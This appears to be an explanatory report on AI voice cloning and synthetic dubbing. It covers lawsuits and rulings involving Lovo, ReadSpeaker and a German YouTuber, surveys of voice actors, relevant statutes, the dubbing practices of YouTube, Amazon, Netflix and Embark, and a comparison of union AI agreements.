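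In October 2019 a user of Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace, asked Sage to record what the user described as test scripts for radio advertisements. Sage asked what they were for. The user, whom the actors identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, replied that only people inside the company would hear them and that the job would "not require rights of any sort". Lovo paid her $400.

In May 2020 another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman for $1,200 to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked the user to guarantee that nobody would rearrange the recordings or use them for any other project. He sent the files only after the user agreed to both conditions.

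In July 2023 the two actors listened to *Deadline Strike Talk*, a podcast about the Hollywood strikes, and heard a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. The podcast had used a voice called "Kyle Snow", which Lovo was selling to its subscribers. Sage then found a clone of her own voice under the name "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played one of her Fiverr recordings next to the clone in a 2020 presentation to investors.

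When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo confirmed that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings but called its use "fully permissioned". It said the two voices had hardly sold and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that Lovo removed them, and say that "Kyle Snow" had been the software's default voice.

### What the New York court allowed

Lehrman and Sage sued Lovo in May 2024 for themselves and other actors whose voices it had used. On 10 July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken let about half of the case go ahead.

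The contract claims survived because the actors had asked questions in writing. New York requires a signed document for agreements that cannot be completed within a year. Oetken found that the Fiverr messages could satisfy this rule because they set out the recordings, the price and the limits on use. He also found that an anonymous screen name could count as a signature.

Those messages probably mattered much more. Fiverr's standard terms let the buyer of a voice-over use it forever for any purpose except commercials, which cost extra. Lovo argued that these terms gave it permission to train its software. Oetken found it plausible that the messages had replaced the standard terms with narrower ones. An actor who had delivered the same files without asking what they were for would have had a much weaker case.

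The claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law also survived. To win, a person must show that someone used their name, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without their written consent. In 2021 the state added a rule on digital replicas of dead performers, and Lovo argued that replicas of living people were therefore outside the older law. Oetken disagreed because New York's courts had already applied that law to computer-generated images of living people, and he saw no reason to treat voices differently. The claims could also proceed even though Lovo sold the clones under invented names.

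Claims under this law expire one year after the first publication, and Lovo had been promoting the clones for longer than that. But a republication starts a new one-year period, and Oetken thought software that keeps producing new clips might count as republishing. This matters particularly to voice actors, who often discover a clone late and by chance.

A consumer protection claim also survived. Lovo had promised its subscribers full commercial rights in whatever they generated, but subscribers could be liable under the Civil Rights Law for using the clones. The actors could sue over that promise because they competed with Lovo and had lost customers to it.

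Federal law gave them much less. Copyright in a sound recording does not stop anyone from imitating the sounds in it, so new lines in a cloned voice did not infringe copyright. Sage's only surviving federal claim was about the original recording in the investor presentation. The claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training on the recordings failed because the complaint never explained what training involves, and Oetken invited the actors to try again. They filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

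The fraud claim failed because New York compensates fraud victims only for money they actually lost, and Lovo had paid the agreed fees. The same reasoning will apply to many freelancers. The court also treated a broken promise about how to use a recording as a breach of contract, not a fraud.

### Lovo's bankruptcy

Lovo asked the court to dismiss the new complaint as well, and Oetken set a hearing for 16 June 2026, but it never took place. Lovo notified the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that on 27 May it had filed for Chapter 7, the American procedure for closing a company and selling its assets. Oetken then halted the case until further notice, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026) reported.

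Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). A company whose assets far exceed its debts does not usually need to liquidate, so the liabilities figure presumably leaves out what the actors might win. According to the Miami Herald, the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, which means that creditors can expect little or nothing.

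It is unclear whether the lawsuit has resumed. If it does not resume, the 2025 ruling will remain a judge's view of which claims an actor may bring, with no finding that Lovo broke the law and no award. The actors have no contractual say over who might buy Lovo's voice models, whereas SAG-AFTRA bargained for a say over such sales in its agreement with Ethovox.

### Gayanne Potter and the train announcements

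In 2025 ScotRail, Scotland's publicly owned train operator, began using an AI voice called "Iona" for announcements on some routes. Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, recognised the voice as her own. She had made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish text-to-speech company. She believed they were for accessibility and e-learning software, according to BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*. STV News' *Actress says ScotRail’s new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission* reported that ReadSpeaker insisted it had a contract to use her voice.

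Potter's position was harder than Lehrman's because she had knowingly recorded for a company that makes artificial voices. The dispute is about how far her permission went, and it is unclear what the contract says about this. She argues that she could not have consented to a kind of AI that did not yet exist.

In February 2025, before ScotRail had bought the voice, her lawyers complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, that ReadSpeaker was misusing personal data because the voice was identifiably hers. The regulator declined the case because ReadSpeaker was based in Sweden and had no British customers using the voice, according to the broadcaster LBC. ScotRail's purchase removed the second reason, but it is unclear whether Potter complained again.

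Publicity worked better. Potter asked on Facebook why ScotRail would choose "a dreadful AI version of me when I'm right here". ScotRail at first had "no plans" to remove Iona, according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*. It changed its mind after a member of the Scottish Parliament raised the case with the First Minister, and it launched a replacement in December 2025.

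The new announcer is also an AI voice, based on that of a ScotRail employee, Vannessa Sloan (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). ScotRail planned to replace Iona entirely during 2026, according to a BBC report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Potter therefore got her voice off the trains, but neither she nor any other voice actor got the work. ScotRail's decision also doesn't stop ReadSpeaker from selling Iona to other customers.

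### The German voice of Bruce Willis

Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German, won his case against a YouTuber who had used an AI imitation of his voice for the commentary in two videos. The YouTuber, who had 190,000 subscribers and an online shop, argued that buying the AI voice gave them the right to use it, particularly for satire (IPKat, *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning*, 2025).

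The court rejected this. Germany's constitution protects a general right of personality, which includes a right to one's own voice, and the imitation was close enough for a significant part of the audience to think Lehmann had recorded the videos. Neither satire nor artistic freedom justified the imitation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator (Regional Court Berlin II)*. On 20 August 2025, the court awarded Lehmann 4,000 euros, 2,000 for each video, plus a further 1,155.80 euros, interest and the costs of the case (LG Berlin II, 2025).

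The damages are small, and a lesser-known actor might not persuade a court that the audience recognised the voice. More importantly, the court held that buying a clone from a supplier was no defence. Oetken had reasoned similarly about Lovo's subscribers a few weeks earlier. Suppliers can hide abroad or go bankrupt, but their customers often have a shop, a brand or a broadcaster to protect. If customers start asking suppliers to prove that the actor consented, that could help actors more than the damages.

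Lehmann had not signed anything that the YouTuber could rely on. A dubbing actor whose contract permits AI use would first have to show that the contract did not cover the clone.

### What voice actors report

The court cases do not show how common these problems are. The PRAC3 interviews and the 2026 VOICE study, which share two researchers, give a better idea, but neither measures frequency.

The 20 actors in the PRAC3 study had between 4 and 20 years' experience, and few had a lawyer or a union behind them. Consent was often a formality that took place without them:

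- An audiobook publisher signed an appendix that allowed it to replicate the narrator's voice. The actor never saw it.
- A game company cloned an actor despite a "No-AI" clause in the contract, which the developers had never read.
- Some clients treated an exchange of emails as a permanent licence.

Actors are especially vulnerable when they audition, because they often have to sign confidentiality agreements while the client promises nothing about the sample. The researchers list five participants who heard their audition recordings in finished work. Actors now treat a request for a long sample as a warning sign, since anything over about a minute may be more useful for cloning than for casting.

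The actors described payment by session fee, time-limited buyout or perpetual buyout. They had come to distrust perpetual buyouts unless the fee was high. They also complained of losing "pick-ups", short follow-up sessions to correct a few lines, because clients could now generate the corrections. One had lost minor roles to AI voices.

In the VOICE study, Sharma and colleagues analysed 569 incidents from public databases and 2,221 Reddit posts and comments. In October and November 2025, they also collected 1,067 reports from 187 people in the United States, 96 of them voice actors. They sorted the results into 82 kinds of risk. Only voice actors and celebrities reported the risks to labour and commercial rights.

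The clearest problem for voice actors was the reuse of their work. One reported that a company had cloned her voice to make pick-ups for a well-known game instead of hiring her again, and that she had begun legal proceedings. Others found that players had modified games to make the actors' characters perform in pornography. The study contains little information on what actors earned or lost.

Both studies probably overstate how typical such experiences are. The VOICE researchers recruited actors through the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American group that campaigns on AI, and people with a grievance are more likely to respond. The 1,067 reports also include suspected incidents that an actor can rarely prove, such as hearing a familiar-sounding voice in an advertisement. Even so, the accounts are detailed and agree on how actors lost control of their recordings.

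NAVA offers a partial remedy, a standard AI rider that actors can attach to any contract, and several of the PRAC3 participants used it. But clients do not have to accept such terms. When one actor's agent asked a television client to confirm that it would not use the recording for AI, the client refused to confirm anything, and the actor turned the work down.

### What statutes add

For an actor who has already signed, the most useful law is California's. Since 1 January 2025, section 927 of the state's Labor Code has made a contract clause on digital replicas unenforceable if it meets three conditions:

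- It allows a replica to do work that the actor would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- Neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union with an agreement covering replicas represented the actor.

The rule applies to new replica performances from that date, even under an older contract. So the phrase "any form or technology now known or unknown" would probably not let a company generate new lines today if the actor had no lawyer when signing. New York has had an almost identical rule since the same date.

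The protection has gaps. A company can argue that it would never have hired the actor for the lines, so the replica did not replace them. A vague clause can still be enforceable if the use fits the contract and the character of the original recording. The rule covers replicas that listeners can readily identify as the actor, but not AI training. It helps only actors whose contracts come under Californian or New York law, so it would probably not help Marston or Potter.

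New York's Civil Rights Law, which helped Lehrman and Sage, offers much less to an actor who signed a release, because written consent defeats the claim. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a voice that people can readily identify, whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation. It can also make companies liable for software whose main purpose is unauthorised copying. An actor would have a strong claim under the Act against a website selling clones of cartoon voices, but a company with a signed release has a defence because the Act covers only unauthorised use. Italy's new offence of spreading harmful AI-falsified voices also applies only when the person has not consented.

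The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, could fill some of the gaps between state laws. It would give everyone in the United States a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorised ones. It would also help some actors who license their voices, because a licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years and would need a reasonably specific description of the uses. Senators introduced the bill in 2024 and again in 2025. It had not become law when the VOICE researchers reviewed American law in early 2026, and its progress since then is unclear.

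European data protection law may help an actor who signed, since people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data. But if the company claims another legal basis, such as the need to perform a contract, withdrawal has no effect. The actor also needs a regulator willing to take the case, and Potter did not find one in Britain.

The marking duty in the EU's AI Act applies regardless of what the actor signed. Companies that supply AI speech systems must mark their output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For evidently artistic or fictional work, a discreet notice is enough. The Act as adopted set August 2026 as the start date. Marking would not have shown Potter, or the listeners of *Deadline Strike Talk*, whose voice the software had copied, so it does little for an actor who signed.

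### Luca Ward's trademark

Luca Ward, the Italian voice of Russell Crowe, has tried to protect himself by applying to register his voice as a sound trademark. In European law, a sound trademark is a recording that lets customers recognize whose goods or services they are buying. Its owner can stop other businesses from using the same or a confusingly similar sound for similar goods.

Lehrman and Sage's trademark claims failed partly because they had not shown that the public treated their voices as a sign of who was behind a product. Registration might be worthwhile for Ward because it would give him a better starting point for showing this, and his fame would help too.

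It is much less clear that registration protects the voice itself. A trademark covers the sound on file, but a clone can say anything. Ward could probably act against an advertisement that reproduced the registered phrase, but a company might argue that an audiobook read in his cloned voice uses a different sound. He can also lose the trademark if he does not use it in business for five years. A trademark owner cannot object to a use he has agreed to, so registration would not undo a release Ward signed earlier.

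## What studios and platforms have done with synthetic voices

In 2025 and 2026, companies used AI dubbing most freely on material that the unions' contracts barely cover, such as videos people post online and foreign titles that nobody had paid to dub. They used it more cautiously on their own expensive series. Amazon and the game studio Embark both changed releases in response to complaints about synthetic voices from viewers, players and actors.

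### YouTube and Meta

YouTube probably runs the most widely heard AI dubbing service, which adds the dub to the original video as an extra soundtrack. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining auto dubbing*, traces the feature to Aloud, a tool that a Google incubator released in March 2022 and that could dub only into Spanish and Portuguese. YouTube formally launched the feature in December 2024, at first for channels focused on knowledge and information, and opened it to everyone in February 2026.

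YouTube's auto-dubbing feature came to cover 27 languages. *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* reported that in December 2025 an average of more than six million people a day watched at least ten minutes of auto-dubbed video, or at least a million hours a day in total. By May 2026 millions of channels were using the feature, according to YouTube (2026).

Early YouTube dubs used stock synthetic voices and did not carry over the speaker's tone. A newer version, Expressive Speech, transfers the speaker's pitch, intonation and energy, and works in eight languages. YouTube switches dubbing on by default for eligible channels, but owners can delete individual languages or turn the feature off. The union contracts, by contrast, generally require consent first.

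Most people who post videos of themselves will probably welcome a bigger audience, but the person speaking in a video may not own the channel. A voice actor who narrates a history channel for a flat fee could find that the narration is being sold to advertisers in 20 languages, with an approximation of the actor's delivery, and that only the channel owner had any say. The contract for the job would determine whether the actor could object.

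Meta's dubbing tool for Facebook and Instagram is opt-in and clones the creator's own voice, so the digital replica is made with that person's consent. It can also handle a second speaker if the two do not talk over each other, but a guest in someone else's video may not have agreed to this.

Nearly all this material would otherwise have gone undubbed, since few people could pay a studio to dub a weekly upload. YouTube won't dub videos longer than two hours, which excludes many feature films. The largest channels did have a reason to hire voice actors, though they now have an automatic alternative. In a two-year pilot, channels added soundtracks recorded by people, and Rijo reports that these channels got more than a quarter of their watch time from viewers using other languages. The cook Jamie Oliver's channel tripled its views.

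### Prime Video

Amazon announced its AI dubbing programme in March 2025 with 12 licensed films and series, including *El Cid: La Leyenda* and *Long Lost*. The new soundtracks were in English and Latin American Spanish. Amazon described the process as a hybrid in which localisation professionals work with AI to control quality, and said it would use it only on titles that "would not have been dubbed otherwise". Amazon did not identify in the announcement whose voices, if anyone's, the software copied. Some customers soon complained that the voices sounded unnatural, according to PetaPixel's *Amazon Tests AI Dubbing for Foreign Movies and TV on Prime Video* (2025).

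Outsiders cannot check whether Amazon's limit keeps synthetic dubs from displacing voice actors, because they don't know what the company would otherwise have commissioned. The limit also doesn't account for dubs made later. Distributors sometimes pay for a dub years after a title's release, when it finds a new audience, and they have less reason to do so once a synthetic one exists.

On a Friday in late 2025, viewers noticed that Amazon's Prime Video was offering dubs marked "AI beta" on Japanese animation. Hodgkins, in *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish*, lists English and Latin American Spanish dubs of the 2018 series *Banana Fish*, the film *No Game, No Life Zero* and the series *Pet*, and a Spanish dub of *Vinland Saga*. Several voice actors condemned the dubs on social media. By the following Wednesday, Amazon had removed all the English dubs and every Spanish one except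 that of *Vinland Saga*.

*No Game, No Life Zero* already had an English dub by human actors. The American distributor Sentai Filmworks had shown it in cinemas in 2017, and another streaming service was carrying it. The end credits of the AI version on Prime Video still named Sentai's cast, although viewers had not heard their voices. Sentai said it had not known about the AI version in advance. Kadokawa, the Japanese company that owns most of the news site that published the article, said it had not approved an AI dub "in any form".

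If Amazon had never licensed Sentai's recording, it could have argued that the title had no dub on Prime Video. On that reading, Amazon's limit protects only the human dubs it has chosen to buy.

The episode also shows that rights holders have leverage that actors lack. A dubbing actors' union bargains with the companies that hire its members, but Amazon hired no actors for these soundtracks. A company that licenses a film to a streaming service can forbid synthetic dubs in the licence, even if no actors are hired. Kadokawa's reply suggests that at least some licensors would want to do so.

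The withdrawal produced no work for actors. *Banana Fish* still had no English soundtrack in March 2026, according to GamesRadar+'s *Amazon is seemingly doubling down on its AI anime dubs, despite backlash*. That month Amazon advertised for a creative director to expand AI dubbing to new languages and kinds of programme, and gave anime as an example. It took the advertisement down after five days, less than a day after the website Anime Corner reported on it. Amazon may have filled the job, dropped it or removed the advertisement because it disliked the attention.

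Amazon has used AI differently for *Maxton Hall*, a German romance that is its most popular foreign-language series. In September 2026 it released new English versions of the first two seasons. Human actors recorded the English dialogue, and software altered the German actors' lip movements to match. Amazon planned to do the same for the third season, due on 9 December.

Prime Video's AI lip-matching feature could help dubbing actors, because mismatched lips are one of the main complaints about human dubbing, but it alters the work of the German cast. Amazon did not say how much of the process it had automated or which AI systems it used, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026).

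### Netflix

Netflix has disclosed more about its use of AI for images than for voices. In a letter to shareholders on 16 July 2026, it said that 300 films and series had used generative AI that year. The examples in TechRadar's *Netflix has admitted to using AI on '300 movies and shows'* (2026) were crowds, historical battles and establishing shots.

In March, two months after many German actors began refusing Netflix's AI clause, the company's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told Politico that performance was the most important part of a dub and that AI, though much cheaper, "runs down the quality of the production". He did expect to use AI for pick-ups, so that a production would not have to call everybody back months later to record a few lines. Business Insider's *How Netflix thinks AI can help it fight off rivals* (2026) reported the interview.

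Pick-ups are paid sessions, and some American voice actors have already lost them to software, though Sarandos presented them as a minor convenience. Italy's Article 22 and Netflix's German rules leave some doubt about whether a company may generate pick-ups without asking the actor.

According to GMT8 Press's summary, *Netflix co-CEO discusses AI movie production and dubbing* (2026), Sarandos added that AI dubbing might improve, but only if human dubbing actors accompanied and trained it. The German actors were objecting to a clause that they read as permission to train AI on their recordings. His comments support their view that the recordings are valuable to Netflix and therefore give them some leverage in negotiations.

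Netflix may already be using some AI dubs. Anime Corner reported that the company began AI dubbing in selected languages in 2025 and advertised for scientists to develop speech technology for "high-quality localization at scale". It is unclear which titles were involved. The assurance about fully automated dubbing that a BFFS board member described would not rule out AI dubbing that people check or direct.

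### Arc Raiders

Apart from Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*, the best-known AI voices in a recent game are in *Arc Raiders*, an online shooter that the studio Embark released in October 2025. They are a useful test of the consent model because the actors agreed and were paid. Kotaku reports that the actors received a licensing fee for recordings that Embark used to build text-to-speech voices. Players mostly hear these voices when they "ping" a location, or mark it for their teammates.

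Embark's chief creative officer, Stefan Strandberg, said the studio had not used generative AI to make *ARC Raiders*, according to Push Square's *As ARC Raiders Takes Off, Developer Embark Defends Its Use of AI* (2025). Embark seems to argue that it had hired the actors whose recordings went into the system. That is a good answer to the charge of taking voices without permission, but the software still produced lines that the actors had never spoken.

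In Eurogamer, Rick Lane gave the game two stars out of five, mainly because of the voices, which he called "abhorrent" on ethical and artistic grounds. 80 Level noted that Embark's explanation about contracted actors had not persuaded him.

Criticism of the AI voices in *Arc Raiders* seems to have kept few customers away. The game sold more than four million copies in its first two weeks and more than 14 million by March 2026, according to Unreal Engine (2026), the website of the software used to build it. Neil Newbon, the actor who plays Astarion in *Baldur's Gate 3*, publicly urged Embark to go back to its actors and re-record the lines, arguing that the game's success meant the studio could now afford to. FRVR's *Arc Raiders devs deserve “props” for replacing AI voices* (2026) reported that Embark had re-recorded some of the lines by the end of March 2026 and that Newbon praised the studio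 for it.

Embark's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, gave quality as the reason, saying that "a real professional actor is better than AI". The studio still generates speech to try out perhaps 15 versions of a line before deciding which to record. It also generates lines that matter less to the player's immersion, using voices that it pays some actors to license. Söderlund said that actors are paid for all their time in the recording booth and that many return for updates. According to PC Gamer's *Embark CEO says 'a real professional actor is better than AI'*, the re-recordings were unlikely to lead to a larger change.

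Whether the synthetic lines replaced anyone depends on what Embark would have done without them. According to PCGamesN's *Arc Raiders has been cutting back its AI voices*, design director Virgil Watkins said the software allowed voiced characters at a time when the studio "did not have capacity" to record them. By his account, those characters would otherwise have had no voices. Embark later re-recorded some lines with actors, which shows that hiring them was feasible for at least those lines once the game was making money.

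The American game contract's fee for every 300 generated lines would probably have removed the saving, because an actor can record far more than 300 short location calls in a session. A studio that keeps adding places and objects to a game could still prefer the software because it would not have to recall the actor each time. It is unclear how much Embark pays for its voice licences or whether the payment rises with the number of lines.

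### What audiences accept

YouTube's figures suggest that viewers will at least put up with AI dubbing. Rijo reports that its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in February 2025 that on videos with dubbed audio, more than 40 per cent of watch time came from viewers who chose a dubbed language, but adds that nobody has independently audited YouTube's numbers. "Chose" may be too strong, because YouTube sets each viewer's default language from their watch history and did not announce a setting that lets people say which languages they want to hear in the original until February 2026. Some of the six million daily viewers had probably just not changed the soundtrack, though they did keep listening for ten minutes.

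Sarandos's evidence suggests the opposite. Netflix ran extensive A/B tests, showing different versions to different groups of viewers, and found that people quickly turn off a dub they don't like, according to GMT8 Press. In its summary, GMT8 Press does not say whether the tests compared human dubs with synthetic ones or just good dubs with bad ones. Sarandos was also speaking in Brussels, where Netflix was asking regulators to keep streaming rules simple, so he had some incentive to sound friendly to actors.

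The two companies may not be contradicting each other. Much of what people watch on YouTube is one person explaining something, which a listener can follow in a flat voice, but drama depends on the performance. Viewers of a foreign cooking video may be grateful to understand it at all, while Netflix subscribers often compare a new dub with the actor's familiar voice.

People's responses also depend on whether they think a machine was involved. Research on translated text has found that people judge a message more harshly when they believe a machine translated it. The French viewers who told Ifop that they would boycott AI dubs were answering a question about AI and had not heard a clip. The anime viewers saw an "AI beta" label before or while listening, so their complaints could reflect dislike of the idea of AI dubbing, problems with the quality of the dubs, or both. Quality was probably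 a factor, since reports described the *Banana Fish* dub as poor.

An experiment could separate these effects by playing the same scene with human and synthetic voices and telling only half the audience which voices were synthetic. It would also need to measure whether people kept watching, as Netflix does, because the sales of *Arc Raiders* suggest that people will criticise synthetic voices and still buy the product. Without such results, the main evidence on audiences is statements from companies with an interest in the answer, including YouTube, which is promoting a dubbing tool, and Netflix, which needs to reassure actors.

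### Work and pay

In the National Association of Voice Actors' 2026 survey, 21 per cent said they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, up six points from a year earlier, according to the association's announcement in KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*. Nearly a third had been asked to license their voice for AI use, often for a single fee, BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026) reported.

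NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) reports 1,379 responses, collected between 22 January and 22 February, compared with 1,305 in the 2025 edition. If everyone answered the question, about 290 people reported a loss in 2026, against roughly 190 the year before. A rise that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance in two random samples, but these were not random. NAVA recruited through social media, Facebook voice-over groups and its own mailing list, which grew from around 3,000 names to around 4,000. Actors who have lost work have more reason to reply, and different people may have answered each year.

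NAVA's announcement refers to people who "have knowingly lost work", while BriefGlance describes losses "in the past year". If the question covered a whole career, the percentage would tend to rise every year even if the number of jobs lost to AI each year stayed the same. A rise in the share who had lost work in the previous 12 months would be much stronger evidence that the problem is getting worse.

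The figure is probably too low because it covers only actors who knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, and an actor who was never called would have nothing to report. According to NAVA, some respondents found out when clients told them that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper, and others when they heard a synthetic version of their own voice. In other cases the work stopped with little or no notice, which could also mean that the client had run out of money.

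British evidence is mostly about how people in the industry feel. In *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025), a survey of subscribers to a British voice-over site, about 58 per cent called the industry unhealthy, 12 per cent called it healthy and the rest were neutral. The site said concern had eased since the previous year, even though AI voices had improved. That may mean the damage was smaller than people had feared, or that those hurt most had stopped subscribing.

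The surveys count the people affected, so an actor who lost one training video counts the same as one who lost a regular client. Forecasts are often expressed in money instead. In December 2024 CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, forecast that by 2028 generative AI would put at risk 56 per cent of the revenue of translators and adapters who work on dubbing and subtitling. This figure does not cover dubbing actors.

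The forecast loss of 56 per cent, spread evenly over four years, would mean a fall of about 19 per cent a year. The French employment count published by Les Voix fell 5.5 per cent between 2023 and 2024. That drop neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, because the count covers people working in dubbing, and a freelance adapter can remain in it while earning half as much. Testing the forecast would require adapters' fees and royalties for each year up to 2028.

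AI dubbing is also unlikely to be the main cause of the French fall, which came before Amazon's programme started. YouTube's formal launch was in December 2024. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 remain the better explanation. As of July 2025, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents classified the threat to dubbing as a hazard, not yet an incident. OECD's *Voice Actors Warn of AI Threat to Dubbing Industry and Demand Safeguards* (2025) reported that companies had used AI dubbing, for instance on a series from the streaming service Viaplay, but the news article it assessed documented no job losses.

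It is similarly hard to tell whether AI is the reason game actors lose work. Söderlund described rising budgets at the largest studios as a problem across the industry and pointed to recent layoffs after *Battlefield 6*. A studio that cancels a game hires no actors for it, regardless of its plans for AI. In advertising and corporate narration, actors may also lose work because a client cuts its budget or replaces a professional with an employee who has a decent microphone.

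Growth in demand can also hide work lost to AI. Dubbed versions account for more than 40 per cent of viewing of Netflix's own Korean unscripted series, and the company now sells such programmes worldwide. If the hours that need dubbing rise by a fifth and software does a tenth of the new total, human actors record 8 per cent more than before, even though AI has taken work they would otherwise have done.

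Organizations such as the American union's health and retirement funds probably have better data but do not publish it by type of work. The funds' records could show whether income from dubbing and games is rising or falling, but they would leave out non-union jobs, such as e-learning and corporate videos, where synthetic voices are a cheap alternative.

Companies' public statements are often too vague to show how much they use synthetic voices. According to a notice on the game store Steam, *Arc Raiders*' developers "may use procedural- and AI-based tools" to help create content, wording that Inverse criticised for conveying as little as possible. Neither players nor actors could tell from it how many lines were synthetic, so actors could not judge how much work was left.

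## The agreements compared

The table compares six sets of terms as they stood in early December 2026. Three are American because SAG-AFTRA agreed to different terms with film studios, game companies and advertisers. The British terms come from Equity's November offer, which members may or may not have accepted.

| Agreement | Form of consent | Pay for a replica | Training | Reuse in other works | Use in a strike | Reporting and enforcement | Who it covers |
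|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: dubbing, 2023 | "Specific agreement", form undefined | No price | Ban, pending a later agreement | Only by specific agreement | No rule | Joint committee with no power to fine; loss of tax credit on subsidised productions | Dubbing workers at companies under the contract |
| Germany: Netflix dubbing, 2025 | Separate and express, also for synthetic voices made from the actor's recordings | No price | General permission to improve AI systems | Separate consent for any role outside the job | No rule | No reports to actors | Actors who sign Netflix's form for German dubs |
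| UK: Equity–Pact offer, 2026 | Permission for each project | Payment due, amount not public | No explicit protection | New permission | No use that needs consent | Access only for people with a business need | Featured actors and stunt performers in film and television |
| US: film and television, 2026 | Separate signature or initials, with a specific description | Daily rate for the days replaced, plus residuals | Notice to the union of some paid licences | New consent; at least a day rate if the film did not employ the actor | No use that needs consent | Arbitration; secure storage | Performers under the union's contract with the studios |
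| US: video games, 2025 | Separate and written, with a specific description | One session fee per 300 lines; at least 7.5 times scale for real-time generation | No ban | New consent for each game, apart from named franchises | Performers can suspend consent | Report within 90 days of release; arbitrators can award only money | Performers at companies that signed |
| US: advertising, 2025 | Specific; can cover later commercials | At least 1.5 session fees per commercial, plus use fees | Only with the union's consent | Same advertiser and product line | Consent lapses | Certificate of deletion within 90 days | Performers in commercials under the contract |

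All six agreements require some form of consent before a company uses an AI copy of an actor's voice in a new work, but they have little else in common. The American contracts set a price for the replica, while the two dubbing agreements leave actors to bargain alone when a company asks for one. The Italian agreement bans AI training, and the German one gives general permission for it. Only the American advertising contract gives performers both a fixed price and a collective say over training.

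Almost all the agreements have weak reporting requirements. Only the game companies must tell an actor afterwards how they used the replica. According to a SAG-AFTRA bulletin, the union's contract for lower-budget games also requires the employer to cooperate when the union wants to establish how the employer used a replica. Under the other agreements, an actor might learn of a breach only by happening to hear it.

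None of the six agreements covers all voice work. The German dubbing terms bind only one streaming service. TRT World lists nine companies covered by the American video game contract, including Activision and WB Games, but the contract does not bind studios that have not signed it.

### Why the terms differ

The simplest explanation is that unions get more when they can stop production, and the video game talks fit it well. In March 2025 the companies refused to protect recordings made before the new contract, but by May, with the strike still on, they had agreed to protect them.

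The explanation fits the other agreements poorly. Hollywood's actors struck for about four months in 2023 and ended up with a contract that let studios clone their voices into other languages. Without a strike, advertisers accepted a higher price for replicas and a union veto on training. DLA Piper (2025) described their agreement as the first major contract SAG-AFTRA had bargained without a strike since 2022. The advertisers may have been influenced by other strikes, since game actors were striking over AI at the time. The Italian unions did strike, but the training ban became public almost nine months after their members went back to work.

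The British talks are the clearest failure. In a letter published by Televisual, Equity members called AI training a red line and complained that producers had scanned thousands of performers without informed consent. In a later vote, 99.6 per cent of voters said they would refuse to be scanned. The offer Equity recommended a year after that still had no explicit protection against training.

Strike threats may have more influence on the rules about strikes. All three American contracts and the British offer limit the use of replicas during a stoppage, but the two dubbing agreements do not. A union can also give up its right to strike for a time. RedShark News noted that under the 2026 film contract, Hollywood's actors cannot strike over AI until 2030.

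Employers' alternatives may also explain why the agreements differ. Subtitles don't explain why Italy's agreement bans training and Germany's permits it, because they are a poor substitute for dubbing in both countries, where audiences expect to hear their own language. In Germany, Netflix's main alternative was other German actors. The voice actors' association itself estimated that a third were still willing to sign, and Netflix could cast most titles from that group.

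Competition from other workers also weakened the American dubbing actors' bargaining position, and they accepted a shorter minimum call partly because they feared that work would leave the country. But advertisers accepted the strictest American terms even though they can hire a non-union narrator for a flat fee at any time. This may be because the actor's fee is a small part of the cost of a large campaign, so an advertiser has less reason to fight over it than a dubbing studio that competes on price.

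Legal standing explains who gets to negotiate. Germany's voice actors' association organised the refusal without bargaining over the terms, while the much larger BFFS had an agreement with Netflix before the dispute began. Like the German voice actors' association, the campaigning associations in France and Italy could embarrass employers but could not sign agreements on behalf of the profession.

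Standing doesn't explain what the negotiators obtained, and BFFS is a good test because it bargained twice within a few months. In February 2025 it and the service-sector union ver.di reached a collective agreement on AI with Germany's film and television producers. Produktionsallianz (2025), the producers' association, says the agreement includes consent for digital replicas, rules on reusing them in other productions and pay for "digital doubles". BFFS's dubbing terms with Netflix, dated 30 April, set no price.

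The Netflix deal is a different kind of document. It supplements pay rules made under copyright law, and BFFS and Netflix wrote that it binds only the two of them, so the terms reach actors through the form they sign. That doesn't explain why the deal has no price, because BFFS chose to leave it out. BFFS board member Till Völger told Galaxus, "We can't stop the wheel from turning," and that outlook may have mattered as much as the union's legal position.

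State support, the last of the four explanations, helped most after a deal existed. Italy's culture ministry made consent and proportionate pay conditions of a tax credit only after unions and employers had signed their contract, and it borrowed the contract's wording. French actors had a decree that requires dubbing in France and a ministry that encouraged talks, but there is still no sign of an industry-wide AI agreement there. American unions negotiated the most detailed prices without comparable federal help, though they had some support from California and New York, whose laws can void vague replica clauses.

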